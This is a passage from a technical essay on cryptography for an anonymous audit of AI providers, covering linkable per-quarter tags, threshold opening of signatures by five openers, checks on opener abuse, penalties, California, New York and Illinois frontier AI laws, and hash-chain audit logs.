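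The formula comes from work on electronic identity cards. *Fast Revocation of Attribute-Based Credentials for Both Users and Verifiers*, by Lueks, Alpár and colleagues, uses it to cancel lost or stolen cards. Each card computes H(epoch ‖ verifier)^r from a secret r, and the verifier checks the result against a list of the values that cancelled cards would produce. *BBS per Verifier Linkability* (Kalos and Bernstein, 2026), a draft for the Internet Research Task Force, specifies much the same construction, so an audit might eventually be able to use standard software for it.

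The tag repeats within a period because it involves no random numbers. The small example from the previous section uses s = 7 and multiplication modulo 23. Suppose the first quarter hashes to 3 and the second to 6. The provider's tag is then 3^7 = 2 on every token in the first quarter and 6^7 = 3 on every token in the second. Another provider with s = 4 would have the tag 3^4 = 12 in the first quarter.

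With numbers this small, anyone could find s by trial and error. In a group of realistic size, the two quarters' tags look unrelated if the decisional Diffie–Hellman assumption holds, meaning that someone who sees g, g^a and g^b cannot tell g^(ab) from a random element. Lueks and colleagues prove, in the random oracle model, that breaking their scheme's unlinkability requires breaking either this assumption or the underlying credential.

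The assumption matters more in an audit than in a card system, because each provider has registered S = h₁^s under its legal name. Anyone who could tell that T and S share an exponent could name the provider behind the linked tokens. On some older curves, the pairing accepts two elements of the same group, so the auditor could check whether e(T, h₁) = e(H(period), S). On the modern curves that the signature already needs, one input has to come from G₂, and the auditor has no element of G₂ that would make the test work.

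For the same reason, Kalos and Bernstein's draft uses a function H that hashes the period directly to a point on the curve, so that nobody knows the point's exponent relative to h₁. If H instead hashed the period to a number y and used h₁^y as the base, the tag would equal S^y, and an auditor could compute S^y for all 12 registered companies and match each tag to a company.

Providers also have to compute the base themselves. Lueks and colleagues describe a dishonest verifier that hands out a base g in one epoch and g^x in the next, then raises an old tag to the power x to get the new one. In the small example, the auditor could hand out 9, which is 3², as the base for the second quarter. The provider's tag would be 9^7 = 4, the square of its earlier tag. An auditor could also announce last quarter's date again and get last quarter's tag back, so providers should refuse any period that has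 ended. If there are several auditors, hashing the auditor's name together with the period keeps them from matching a provider's tags with each other's.

### When the secret leaks

Someone who steals s can identify the provider's piles from the current quarter and every past one. Doing this for ten years of quarterly audits would take 40 exponentiations. The provider can get a new credential for future audits, but it can't change the tags already in the log.

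One precaution is to put a second secret in the credential and use it only for tags. Kalos and Bernstein separate the two kinds of secret because some users may have to show their pseudonym secret to a monitor. In their hypothetical example, a company uses a different pseudonym with each vendor when it buys hazardous chemicals, and a monitor that knows the pseudonym secret can add up the purchases. In an audit, a regulator with a provider's tag secret could link that provider's tokens without being able to sign as it, but the regulator could link past tokens as well as future ones.

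Lueks and colleagues handle that problem better. In their system, a central authority keeps the secrets of cancelled cards and gives verifiers only the values for the current epoch, so a cancelled card's earlier uses stay unlinked. An audit doesn't need the central authority, because a provider on probation could publish its own tags for the next four quarters, with a proof that they have the same exponent as its registered S. Everybody could then follow its record during the probation, and its older piles would stay anonymous.

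Kalos and Bernstein's draft also allows N secrets instead of one, used as the coefficients of a polynomial that gives a different exponent in each context. If the secrets are random, any N of these exponents are independent, so even a quantum computer couldn't link a provider's tags from up to N quarters. This wouldn't help the audit much, because the token also contains the provider's encrypted identity, which the same computer could decrypt.

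### Twelve tags, twelve scores

The auditor sorts the 12,000 tokens by tag, which only requires comparing strings of bytes, and then gives each of the 12 tags one score. Eleven tags have five dangerous answers each and one has 140, so the auditor asks the openers to open one token with that tag instead of all 195.

The auditor can also count the tokens in each pile. If a provider withheld 60 awkward answers, its pile would have only 940 of the expected 1,000 tokens, although the auditor couldn't tell from the count alone whether the provider or the relay had lost them. A pile of more than 1,000 would mean that somebody had signed answers to prompts outside the audit. *Sponsored Group Signature and its Application to Privacy-preserving Guest Access* uses similar counting in a smart building, where guest passes from the same host are linkable so that the building can limit each host to k passes.

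### Who can link, and when

With the tag H(period)^s, anyone who can read the log can tell which tokens came from the same provider. This lets outsiders check the auditor's arithmetic. It also gives rivals and journalists the same 12 profiles as the auditor, and they may recognise a provider from its answers.

Qiao and colleagues try to let only the auditor link tokens. Each VeilAudit record contains an encrypted value derived from the user's identity, and fresh random numbers make every ciphertext look different. The auditor has a test key that shows whether two ciphertexts hide the same value, without revealing the value. The prototype ran between 24 and 39 million of these tests a second. The audit's 12,000 tokens form about 72 million pairs, so testing every pair would take two or three seconds. Comparing each token with one member of each existing pile of linked tokens would take at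 most 144,000 tests. The zero-knowledge proofs that tie the encrypted value to the identity are slower, at about 1.2 seconds each, so one provider would need about 20 minutes of computing for its 1,000 tokens, which is no obstacle over three months.

As published, though, VeilAudit lets anyone link a user's records, not just the auditor. Every record also includes a commitment to the user's public key, which is identical in all of that user's records because the algorithm always computes it with the same random number. The security proof assumes that only the ciphertexts could link two records, so it doesn't cover this. Keeping the commitment out of the public record would probably repair the scheme. The encrypted value also stays the same indefinitely, so the auditor could follow a user for years. An audit would have to add the quarter to the text that the value is computed from, so that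 it changes each quarter.

Even a repaired version has a serious drawback for an audit, because only someone with the test key can check the sorting. An auditor who wanted to protect one provider could spread its dangerous answers over the other piles, and nobody without the key could show this. Some schemes give the key to a separate linking authority, which can refuse improper requests, but then someone has to monitor the authority too. Public tags seem the better choice unless the piles turn out to be easy to recognise.

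The scheme by Kiayias and colleagues links a member's signatures only after that member comes under suspicion. Each member has a tracing secret x, which the group manager also knows. Every signature includes a pair P = g^k and Q = g^(xk) with a new random k, and without x the pairs look unrelated. To trace a suspect, the manager reveals x, and any number of agents can then check the signatures in parallel for those where P^x = Q. The agents can't use x to sign as the suspect, and they learn nothing about who signed the rest. This scheme relies on the random oracle model. Libert and Yung's scheme, in *Efficient Traceable Signatures in the Standard Model*, doesn't, and its signatures take less than 2.6 kilobytes.

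Tracing can't replace the tag, because it requires a suspect. Until somebody reveals x, the 140 dangerous answers look unrelated. But tracing could be a useful addition once the openers have named a provider, because a regulator may want to see that provider's record from earlier quarters. With tags alone, and without the provider's cooperation, the openers would have to open one token from each old pile until they found the right one, naming innocent companies along the way. With the tracing secret, they could identify the right pile and leave the other 11 closed. However, somebody would have to hold a secret that can trace each provider back to the day it enrolled. An audit that adopted tracing should have the five openers share these secrets in the same way as the opening key.

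Traceable signatures also let members claim their own signatures. Libert and Yung tie each claim to the member's long-term public key, so that a dishonest member can't copy another member's claim. A provider in the audit can claim its signatures even if the designers don't want it to, by proving that T and S have the same exponent. The company with the best score has a reason to do so, and its competitors may feel that they have to follow. If 11 companies claim their piles, everyone knows whose the twelfth is, even though the openers never agreed to reveal it. The enrolment contract could forbid claims, but I know of no tag of this form that would make them impossible.

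### Linking only after k uses

Other schemes keep signatures unlinkable until a signer exceeds a set number of uses. The simplest limit is one use, as in *Traceable Ring Signature*, which detects double votes.

Lueks and colleagues describe a way to allow more uses per epoch by having m numbered bases instead of one. The user picks an unused number each time, and a tag repeats only if a number is reused. With m = 1,000, a provider could sign 1,000 answers under 1,000 different tags, and the next answer would have to repeat one of them. The auditor wants to sort answers by provider without capping their number, but this scheme caps them and leaves them unsorted. The provider's servers would also have to keep track of which numbers they had used.

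A limit on bad answers would be more useful. *k-Anonymous Group Signatures* (Banerjee, Bozhko and Rupp, 2025) addresses encrypted messaging, where a user should stay anonymous until others have reported a set number of distinct illegal items. According to the paper, earlier schemes either make signers keep records of past use or have a tracing time that grows as n^k, where n is the number of signatures and k is the threshold. For the audit's 195 dangerous answers and a threshold of 11, n^k is about 10^25, which makes tracing infeasible. The paper's main scheme needs no records and its tracing time grows as n + k, here 206, but it gives up unlinkability. A second scheme keeps unlinkability, with a tracing time that grows as n²k, or about 418,000. These figures are growth rates rather than counts of operations, but both schemes look practical at this scale. The paper leaves open whether one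 scheme can combine record-free signing, the faster tracing and unlinkability.

The paper's main scheme seems the closer fit, since the audit already lets tokens from the same provider be linked within a quarter. The scheme would add a cryptographically enforced threshold that prevents tracing before the eleventh bad answer, though someone would still have to decide which answers are bad.

### How long a period should last

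Lueks and colleagues want epochs so short that a user normally never shows a card to the same verifier twice in one epoch. An audit needs periods long enough for auditors to distinguish a bad provider from an unlucky one. The table compares a provider exactly at the 1% limit with one that gives dangerous answers twice as often, assuming 1,000 prompts per provider per quarter.

| Period | Answers per tag | Expected dangerous answers at 1% | Expected at 2% | Gap in standard deviations |
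|---|---|---|---|---|
| Week | 77 | 0.8 | 1.5 | 0.9 |
| Month | 333 | 3.3 | 6.7 | 1.8 |
| Quarter | 1,000 | 10 | 20 | 3.2 |
| Year | 4,000 | 40 | 80 | 6.4 |

With weekly tags, a provider at the limit would have two or more dangerous answers in about 18% of weeks, so the auditor could hardly accuse a provider because of two in one week. Nor could the auditor link a provider's dangerous answers from different weeks, even if its rate was 2%. With yearly tags, the provider at 2% would stand out clearly, but anyone could study 4,000 of its answers for signs of who wrote them. They could also see which day the answers changed and compare that with the companies' announcements of new models. A quarter seems a reasonable compromise for a provider as bad as the one in the example, but rather short for one that is only slightly over the limit.

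The audit could soften this tradeoff by letting some records carry over. A provider can prove that its tags from two quarters have the same exponent without revealing the exponent. Kalos and Bernstein suggest something similar for users who move to a different curve, who can present both pseudonyms so that the verifier can link them. Suppose the auditor flags every tag with more than eight dangerous answers. In the next quarter, each provider would have to prove either that its new tag shares a secret with a flagged one or that it doesn't. Cryptographers have proofs for both statements, and neither reveals the provider's name. Only flagged providers would build up longer histories, so only they would face a greater risk of being identified by people studying their answers. A flagged provider might prefer to drop out, but with 12 known members, its absence would be easy to notice.

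### One company, one credential

This assumes that each company has only one s. Suppose the guilty provider also enrols a subsidiary, which serves the same model. The two now receive 2,000 prompts between them and give 280 dangerous answers. The company can sign all 280 with the subsidiary's key, along with 720 harmless answers, and sign the remaining 1,000 harmless answers with its own. Each key then signs 1,000 answers, as expected. The parent gets a perfect score, and the openers name a subsidiary that the company can do without. The signatures are all valid, so checking them more carefully would reveal nothing.

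The issuer has to prevent this at enrolment. Rejecting duplicate values of S doesn't help, since the company would choose two different secrets. In Kalos and Bernstein's draft, the issuer adds its own random number to each user's secret. This stops anyone from enrolling with a stolen secret, but it doesn't stop one user from obtaining two secrets.

*SyRA* (2025) addresses Sybil attacks, in which one party poses as several. A distributed issuer turns an existing identity, such as a government identity number, into one unique key, from which the holder can produce unlinkable pseudonyms for different contexts. A company that enrolled twice under the same registration number would get the same key both times, and so the same tag. But a subsidiary has its own registration number and would get its own key. The issuer therefore needs a rule about ownership, such as one credential per corporate group,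 and must investigate who controls each applicant. That is probably manageable with 12 large companies, but would be harder if the audit admitted the many smaller firms that resell access to other companies' models.

Replacing a credential raises the same problem in a milder form. A provider that reports a stolen key in the middle of a quarter needs a new s, which changes its tag. If its first pile already contained nine dangerous answers, it could falsely report a theft to start a new pile. The issuer could make replacements valid only from the next quarter, or require the provider to prove that the old and new tags are both its own. For a routine renewal, Kalos and Bernstein's draft lets the issuer reuse its random number, so the user keeps the same secret and pseudonyms.

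## Opening a signature and punishing the provider

With tags, the auditor can show that one provider wrote all 140 dangerous answers in the example, but still doesn't know which company it is. To find out, three of the five openers have to decrypt the identity inside one of the tokens.

### From complaint to name

An opening would go roughly like this:

1. The auditor sends the openers a complaint with the 140 prompts, answers, challenges and tokens, and the rule that the provider broke.
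2. Each opener verifies the tokens, checks that the tags match, and hashes the prompts and answers to confirm that they are the ones the provider signed. The openers also read the answers. Since the limit is 10, the complaint succeeds if they agree with the auditor about 11 of the 140.
3. Each opener who accepts the complaint uses its share of the secret key to compute a partial decryption of one token, and publishes it with a proof that it is correct.
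4. Anyone can combine three partial decryptions to recover S, the value that the company registered when it enrolled.
5. The register gives the legal name next to S, along with the company's own signature on S.
6. A judge or regulator checks the proofs and decides on a penalty.

The openers could also hear the accused provider before step 3. The provider would recognise its own tag in the complaint and could sign a defence with the same key. The openers would know that the defence came from the accused provider without learning its identity. The provider might argue that some of the supposedly dangerous instructions appear in school chemistry textbooks.

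### Decrypting the identity

The scheme adapted from Boneh and colleagues encrypts S in three group elements. ElGamal encryption needs only two and is secure under the decisional Diffie–Hellman assumption, which the tag already relies on. Switching to ElGamal would shorten a token from 480 bytes to 400.

The openers' secret key is a number y, and their public key is Y = h^y. To encrypt S, the provider picks a fresh random number r and puts the pair (h^r, S·Y^r) in the token. Raising the first part to the power y gives h^(ry), which is the same as Y^r. Dividing the second part by it therefore leaves S:

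S·Y^r / (h^r)^y = S·h^(yr) / h^(ry) = S.

The small example from earlier uses multiplication modulo 23 and h = 2, whose powers repeat every 11 steps. The provider with s = 7 registered S = 2^7 = 13. Suppose y = 5, so Y = 2^5 = 9. If the provider picks r = 6, the first part is 2^6 = 18 and the second is 13·9^6 = 13·3 = 16. To decrypt (18, 16), the openers compute 18^5 = 3 and then 16/3 = 13, because 13·3 is 16 modulo 23.

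The openers have to verify the whole token before they decrypt this pair. Anyone can multiply its two parts by h^k and Y^k to get a different-looking encryption of the same identity. A rival trying to find out who wrote a harmless answer could disguise that answer's encrypted identity this way and attach it to a dangerous answer, so that the openers would decrypt it. But the rival couldn't produce the zero-knowledge proof required for a valid token without the provider's s.

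### Splitting the key among five openers

Adi Shamir's method hides y in a random parabola. In the small example, the parabola could be

f(x) = 5 + 2x + 2x² (modulo 11),

where f(0) = 5 is the secret key. Opener 1 receives f(1), opener 2 receives f(2), and so on.

| Opener | Share of the key | Partial decryption (18 raised to the share) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 12 |
| 2 | 6 | 8 |
| 3 | 7 | 6 |
| 4 | 1 | 18 |
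| 5 | 10 | 9 |

For any parabola, f(0) = 3·f(1) − 3·f(2) + f(3). Openers 1, 2 and 3 could therefore compute 27 − 18 + 7 = 16, which is 5 modulo 11. Openers 3, 4 and 5 would use the weights 10, −15 and 6 and get 115, which is also 5 modulo 11.

They shouldn't do this, though, because whoever learned y could open every token in the audit. They apply the weights to the partial decryptions instead. Openers 1, 2 and 3 publish 12, 8 and 6, and anyone can compute

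12³ · 8⁻³ · 6 = 3 (modulo 23),

which is the 18^5 needed above. Dividing 16 by 3 gives S = 13 again, and nobody has learned y. The three published numbers are useless for opening other providers' tokens, which contain different values of h^r.

Anyone who chose the parabola alone would know y, so the openers can create it jointly. Each opener chooses its own parabola and privately gives every opener one point on it. Each opener then adds up the five points it holds. The sums lie on a parabola that nobody has seen, and the openers can publish Y without anyone knowing y. Mishra and colleagues use this kind of distributed key generation in VeilFL, their system for anonymous federated learning.

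A stricter design would require all five openers. In *Efficient Distributed Tag-Based Encryption and its Application to Group Signatures*, Ghadafi gives a formal model in which every tracing manager has to take part, and says a threshold version follows easily. Requiring everyone would protect innocent providers better, but a guilty provider could stay anonymous by bribing just one opener.

### Proving that the name is right

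Without proofs, a single dishonest opener could choose whom to blame. Suppose opener 3 waits until openers 1 and 2 have published 12 and 8, then publishes 2 instead of 6. The combination comes to 1 instead of 3, and the decryption gives 16 instead of 13. The company with s = 4 registered S = 2^4 = 16, so the openers would wrongly accuse it of writing the 140 answers.

A proof by David Chaum and Torben Pedersen prevents this. At setup, each opener's share y_j becomes the exponent of a public value, Y_j = h^(y_j). The opener later has to prove that its partial decryption W_j is h^r raised to the same share. It does this by running Schnorr's protocol on both values at once: it publishes h^k and (h^r)^k for the same random k, and answers the hashed challenge c with z = k + c·y_j. Anyone can then check two equations:

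- h^z = h^k · Y_j^c
- (h^r)^z = (h^r)^k · W_j^c

Opener 1 has share 9 and public value 2^9 = 6. If k = 5, it publishes 2^5 = 9 and 18^5 = 3. For the challenge c = 3, the answer is 5 + 3 × 9 = 32, or 10 modulo 11. Both sides of the first equation equal 12, and both sides of the second equal 9. If opener 3 had published 2 instead of 6, it could have satisfied both equations only by luck, and the chance of that is negligible with numbers of realistic size.

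In VeilFL, the hash also covers the committee, the member and the case, so nobody can reuse a proof from one case in another. An audit could similarly include the complaint number in the hash.

A judge then has to check the token, three of these proofs and the company's signature on S. The judge does not have to trust the openers or the issuer about who signed, but still has to decide whether the answers broke the rules. Most of the legal argument will probably be about that question.

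### Counting faults before naming anyone

A provider with 140 dangerous answers is easy to judge, but one with 16 is harder, because a provider whose true rate is exactly the permitted 1% would give 16 or more in about 5% of quarters. If all 12 providers were at the limit and the openers named everyone with 16 or more, they would name at least one company in about 45% of quarters. If they named a provider only after it gave 16 or more in two consecutive quarters, the chance of naming at least one would fall to about 3% for any given pair of quarters. But tags change every quarter, so the openers need a way to recognise a repeat offender without learning its name.

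VeilFL uses two committees with no members in common to identify a participant after q confirmed faults. A participant with secret u attaches an encryption of U = g^u to every submission. The issuer's directory contains J = K^u instead of U, where K = g^κ and κ is a key shared among the members of the identification committee. After a confirmed fault, the tracing committee decrypts U, and the public log counts the participant's faults under U. Once the count reaches q, the identification committee computes U^κ = K^u = J, and the issuer looks up J in its directory.

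For example, a participant with u = 7 has the handle 2^7 = 13. If κ = 3, then K = 8 and the directory lists the participant under 8^7 = 12. The identification committee gets from 13 to 12 by computing 13³. In a group of realistic size, nobody without κ could match the two, even with the directory.

The number q is a rule that the mathematics does not enforce. The exponentiation works as well after one fault as after five, so the system depends on enough members of the identification committee refusing to act early.

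| Operation in VeilFL | Median time |
|---|---|
| Enrolment, participant's side | 2.07 ms |
| Enrolment, issuer's side | 0.77 ms |
| Creating a submission | 2.11 ms |
| Checking a submission, in a batch of 1,000 | 1.86 ms |
| Revealing a handle, two of three members | 1.85 ms |
| Identifying a participant, two of three members | 1.80 ms |
| Revealing a handle, five of nine members | 3.97 ms |
| Identifying a participant, five of nine members | 4.27 ms |

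Mishra and colleagues measured these times on a single computer and left out network delays. The public part of a submission takes 608 bytes. In an audit, the openers would spend days or weeks reading answers, so a few milliseconds of arithmetic would not matter.

AI providers would have to register J instead of S. The issuer could no longer see S at enrolment, because that would let it recognise the handle later. VeilFL's participants solve this by mixing a second random number into the value they send to the issuer. The definition of a fault would also have to change. Tags already link a provider's answers within a quarter, so it makes more sense to count bad quarters than bad answers. The rules could require two bad quarters for a provider with 16 dangerous answers and one for a provider with 140.

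The evidence is a bigger problem. VeilFL's log can't repeat the private validity check, so it accepts a rejection only if two independent servers have both signed it. The nearest equivalent would be two auditors who score the same pile separately and sign the same verdict. This would roughly double the work of scoring, although the second auditor would only need to score piles that the first had flagged.

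VeilFL also starts a new fault history whenever a committee or its key changes. That may be acceptable for a training project that lasts a few months. In an audit that runs for years, openers will resign and organisations will close, and a provider's faults shouldn't be erased because an opener has retired. The audit would need a way to replace members while keeping the old counts. It would also need a second committee of trustworthy organisations, and even the five for the first committee may be hard to find.

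### Stopping the openers from abusing their power

Three corrupt openers could meet privately and decrypt any token they liked. Decrypting a token doesn't change it, so the provider would never find out. A rule requiring the openers to log each request first wouldn't prevent this, because they could decrypt without logging. Designers have tried several ways to limit this power.

*Accountable Metadata-Hiding Escrow* (Kohlweiss and Miers, 2015) lets users check afterwards whether an authority could trace them. In each period, the authority gives every user a key for encrypting the identity in their signatures. A suspect gets a disguised copy of the authority's own key, while everyone else gets a disguised copy of a key whose ciphertexts nobody can decrypt. The authority disguises a key by raising both of its parts to the same random power, so users can't tell which kind they have. When the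 period ends, the authority reveals the random power, and the user can check which kind of key they were given.

This doesn't suit the audit, because the authority has to choose its suspects before they sign anything. If the guilty provider had received the undecryptable key in January, nobody could open its 140 answers in March. Kohlweiss and Miers also sketch a version for past messages, in which the authority secretly extracts a suspect's key when the suspect renews. That version is still better suited to tracing a company the openers have already named, whereas the auditor needs to find out who signed the messages it has. The authority could extract all 12 keys and try each one, but it would later have to tell all 12 companies that it had traced them.

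Their suggestion of a public ledger would be useful anyway. By putting every disguised key in the ledger, the authority can prove that it is tracing no more than a certain share of users without showing which ones. They propose this to replace the transparency reports in which companies disclose how many government requests they receive, since readers currently cannot check the numbers.

Daza and colleagues separate the power to open signatures from the power to monitor openings. Under their definition of mutual accountability, the manager is answerable for every attempt to unmask a signer and is protected from false accusations of abuse. The monitors don't have to be the same kind of organisation as the openers, so an industry association could monitor openings without being able to open signatures itself.

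*Frontdoors, Not Backdoors* (Mishra, Chevalley and colleagues, 2026) assigns the roles in more detail. It covers national digital identity, where someone could sell anonymous proofs of age to teenagers. Each use of a credential comes with an encryption of the user's identity, and opening it involves the police, a court and a privacy organisation. If the police and the court collude, the privacy organisation can detect the misuse and block any more of it. In an audit, a regulator, a court and a body chosen by the providers could fill these roles.

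The VeilFL paper describes a design called PAPR, which hides the committee's membership from the authority. The authority has to post a public request to reach the members, so it can't approach them secretly. The design needs a large pool of possible members, because the authority could easily guess most of a committee of five drawn from six organisations.

In *Bifurcated Signatures*, Libert, Nguyen and colleagues use a public rule, rather than the authority's judgment, to determine whether each message is traceable. The rule takes the message, the signer's identity and some private context, and returns 0 or 1. If it returns 0, the authority can open the signature. If it returns 1, the signature contains an encryption of zero instead of the signer's name, and even someone with all the authorities' keys can't find the signer. Outsiders can't tell the two kinds of signature apart. The signer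 knows beforehand which kind the rule requires and can't produce the other. In one of their examples, a bank transfer is traceable only above a certain amount.

A rule that tests whether an answer is dangerous is much harder to write than one that tests whether an amount is above 10,000. The provider would probably have to run a classifier on its answer and prove the result in zero knowledge. If the classifier missed a dangerous answer, the provider would stay anonymous permanently, even if a court wanted its name. A rule based on the subject of the prompt would be easier to write. For instance, it could make answers to questions about weapons traceable but not answers about tax law.

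| Approach | Main cost | Can an investigation stay secret? |
|---|---|---|
| Kohlweiss and Miers | Signatures of 11 to 45 KB; suspects chosen in advance in the basic version | Yes, until the period ends |
| Daza and colleagues | A separate group of monitors | Not from the monitors |
| Mishra, Chevalley and colleagues | Three institutions; 13–16% more computation for the user | Probably from the suspect, but not from the privacy organisation |
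| PAPR | A large pool of possible committee members | No, since the request is public |
| Libert and colleagues | A rule simple enough to prove; no practical quantum-safe version yet | Yes for traceable messages, but the rest can never be opened |

Secrecy matters less in an audit than in a police investigation, where a suspect who hears about a wiretap can destroy evidence or stop talking. The auditor already has the provider's signed answers, so the provider can't do much if it hears about a complaint. The audit can therefore announce every request for an opening before anyone decrypts anything, and separate monitors plus public notice look like the best combination. The openers should also delete their key shares once the deadline for appeals has passed, and start each year with a new key. If at least three of the five delete their shares, anyone who corrupts the openers later will find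 too few shares to open old tokens.

### Punishing false accusations

An auditor may also abuse openings by filing weak complaints to find out who is behind a pile. *Lacan* (Takada, Yoshinaka and colleagues, 2026) deals with a similar problem in anonymous networks, where relays pass on messages so that the receiver can't see who sent them.

In Lacan, each receiver publishes a contract, a function that anyone can compute to check whether a message is acceptable. It might reject any message containing a word from a public blocklist. The sender signs the start of each session with a traceable signature that includes the time, and the contract in force at that time applies to the whole session. If the receiver reports a message, a separate verifier checks that it breaks the contract and asks the relays whether they forwarded it. If the report is valid, the verifier opens the signature and gives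 the receiver a trapdoor for recognising the offender's other sessions. If the message is acceptable, or most relays deny having forwarded it, the verifier blames the receiver.

Both rules would be worth copying. The scoring rules should be fixed before the quarter starts, and the signed message could include their hash so that an auditor couldn't tighten them later to catch a particular pile. An auditor should pay for complaints that fail, perhaps from its own deposit.

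However, Lacan's contracts have to be exact. Takada and colleagues exclude vague rules because people could interpret them freely to unmask senders. They suggest that verifiers could judge messages themselves, but admit that this would make it harder to hold receivers responsible for false reports. An AI audit has the same difficulty. If the openers disagree with the auditor about 135 of the 140 answers, the auditor was probably careless or dishonest, but if they disagree about 60, that quarter's answers may just have been hard to score.

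Lacan also avoids public-key operations on individual packets. A sender signs once per session and authenticates the packets with codes that need much less computation, which makes sending data about 10,000 times lighter than setting up the session. The audit doesn't need this for 12,000 tokens, but it could help if providers had to sign their answers to ordinary customers. However, accountability in Lacan requires a majority of the relays on a path to be honest, and each relay has to keep records of what it forwarded, which take up 3.6 terabytes per day at 5.4 gigabits per second. Takada and colleagues also describe a version with several verifiers, more than half of whom must agree to open a signature.

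### Cancelling a credential

Once the openers have named a provider, the most obvious penalty is to expel it from the group. This is slightly awkward because the openers recover S = h₁^s, not s. They can't compute the provider's next tag, H(period)^s, so the auditor wouldn't recognise the provider in the following quarter.

With 12 providers, the simplest way to expel one is to let credentials expire. The auditor rejects the expelled provider's known tag for the rest of the quarter. The issuer then publishes a new key and issues new credentials to the other 11 companies, which would take a few milliseconds of computing at VeilFL's speed. The expelled provider's older tokens stay as anonymous as before.

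Frequent renewal would be a nuisance in a larger group, so the issuer could instead publish a revocation list of cancelled values of S. Every provider would then include in each token a proof that its secret doesn't match any entry. This doesn't expose earlier tokens either, but in the simplest version the proof grows with the list.

A list of secrets exposes earlier tokens, because anyone who knows s can find all the provider's old piles. Lacan's trapdoor has the same effect, since a receiver that kept old signatures can test them. A provider that broke the rules once would have its whole history published, including the quarters in which it did nothing wrong. If the auditor needs to recognise a cancelled credential, it is better to give the auditor a value that works for only one quarter, as Lueks and colleagues do with lost identity cards.

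Expulsion may not be much of a punishment. A company without a credential can keep selling its model and no longer has to undergo audits. Losing the credential is a penalty only if customers, insurers or regulators require one. Each expulsion also makes the remaining providers a little easier to identify, because it shrinks the anonymity set, for example from 12 providers to 11.

### Deposits and publicity

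Each provider could pay a deposit under its own name when it enrols, and lose the deposit if the openers name it as the signer. The amount should be the same for every provider, and the money should go to somebody other than the auditor, who would otherwise profit from every guilty verdict. A deposit is easier to collect than a fine, especially from a foreign company. Software could check the openers' proofs and release the money automatically, but a person should approve the payment because the proofs show only that the openers named the right provider, not that the verdict was fair.

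Publishing the company's name may do more damage than either of the other penalties, and nobody can undo it. A court can refund a deposit after a successful appeal, but customers who have left may not come back. The openers could therefore encrypt their partial decryptions, send them to the regulator first, and publish them only after the appeal. The public version should contain hashes of the prompts instead of their text, so that the other 11 providers can't see the test prompts.

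### What three state laws require

A government can fine a provider only for breaking a law. California, New York and Illinois now have laws on frontier AI, meaning models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. The main duties in these laws apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
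| Published safety framework | Yes | Yes | Yes, from 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Annual independent audit | No | No | Yes, from 2028 |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $3 million for repeat violations | $1 million, then $3 million |

The figures for California and New York come from the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026), and the Illinois penalties from Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). New York starts enforcing its law in January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

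Of the three, only Illinois requires an audit (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). An audit that hides the provider's name could not satisfy this requirement. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the developer itself has to hire the auditor and give it access to unredacted internal documents, so the auditor could hardly avoid knowing whose documents it was reading. The auditor assesses the developer's internal controls, including which senior staff are responsible for them, and the lead auditor signs the report. Within 30 days, the developer publishes a redacted copy on its own website. The law also requires the auditor to check whether the company followed its procedures, while the anonymous audit examines how its model behaves.

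The Illinois law shares one of the anonymous audit's aims. It forbids the developer and the auditor from having a financial interest in each other, and forbids payment that depends on the result. However, the developer still chooses and pays the auditor, who may hope to be hired again next year.

California and New York don't require audits, so an anonymous audit wouldn't conflict with an audit duty there. Providers would still have to meet their other duties. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an archived copy of the law, requires developers to publish a safety framework and transparency reports, which a company can only do under its own name. The reports have to state how far outside evaluators were involved. A provider could truthfully say that it took part in an anonymous audit without revealing its tag or its score.

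New York's registration rule could help an issuer that wants to give one credential to each corporate group. According to Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act*, large developers have to file a statement with the state's Department of Financial Services before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York. The statement identifies the company and, if it is privately or closely held, its owners, which is much the same information the issuer needs.

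The 140 dangerous answers might not lead to a fine, even with the company's name attached. In California and Illinois, a critical safety incident generally involves death, injury or other serious harm, or a model that deceives its developer outside a test. Answers to an auditor's prompts are unlikely to qualify. According to Counsel Stack's *Cal. Business and Professions Code § 22757.15* (2026), California penalizes companies for missing documents, false statements, unreported incidents and failure to follow their own frameworks.

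The last of these could be used to enforce the audit. In California and Illinois, a company's framework has to describe how it uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks. A provider could promise in its framework to take part in the anonymous audit, accept openings and stay below the limit of 10 dangerous answers. If the openers then named it for giving 140, the California attorney general could argue that it had failed to comply with its own framework. But a provider could avoid this risk by leaving the promise out. The fine would also be at most $1 million per violation, less than 0.2% of the annual revenue of any company large enough for the rule to apply. A contract with a large deposit would probably deter providers more than any of the three laws.

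## Tamper-evident audit logs

A provider about to lose a large deposit will look for faults in the evidence. In the example, the tokens prove that the provider signed the 140 dangerous answers, but not that the auditor chose its questions before seeing any answers or kept all the results. An auditor who wanted to make one pile look bad could have collected 5,000 answers and kept the worst 1,000. One who wanted to protect the provider could have thrown away 135 of the 140. The signatures on the remaining answers would be valid either way, so the audit also needs an ordered record that nobody can edit unnoticed. In the example, a log operator separate from the auditor keeps this record.

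### Hash chains

The simplest tamper-evident log is a hash chain, in which each hash covers both the new entry and the previous hash:

H_i = Hash(H_(i−1) ‖ entry_i).

If someone changes entry 417, H_417 changes, and so does every later hash. Anyone who saved the 32-byte hash H_12000 can recompute the chain and see that it no longer ends in the same value.

This works only if someone other than the operator has recorded the hash. Otherwise the operator can alter entry 417, recompute the hashes from there on in a fraction of a second, and present a chain that looks intact. The operator can also delete the last 200 entries undetected, because the remaining entries still form a valid chain.

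*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* comes with a small Python library that uses such a chain. The library adds a record when developers register a dataset, train a model or approve a release, and a checking function replays the chain and reports the first mismatch. The library shows that developers can add this kind of logging with little new code, but the paper gives no measurements of speed or resistance to attack. The library doesn't sign its hashes or store them with an outside party, so anyone who can write to the file can alter a record and rebuild the chain to match. The paper suggests signatures and outside timestamps for stronger versions, and an audit that can cost a company its deposit would need both.

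### Merkle trees

A hash chain is inefficient for checking a single entry. To prove to a court that entry 1 belongs to a chain of 12,000 entries, the auditor would have to supply at least one hash for each of the other 11,999, or about 384 KB.

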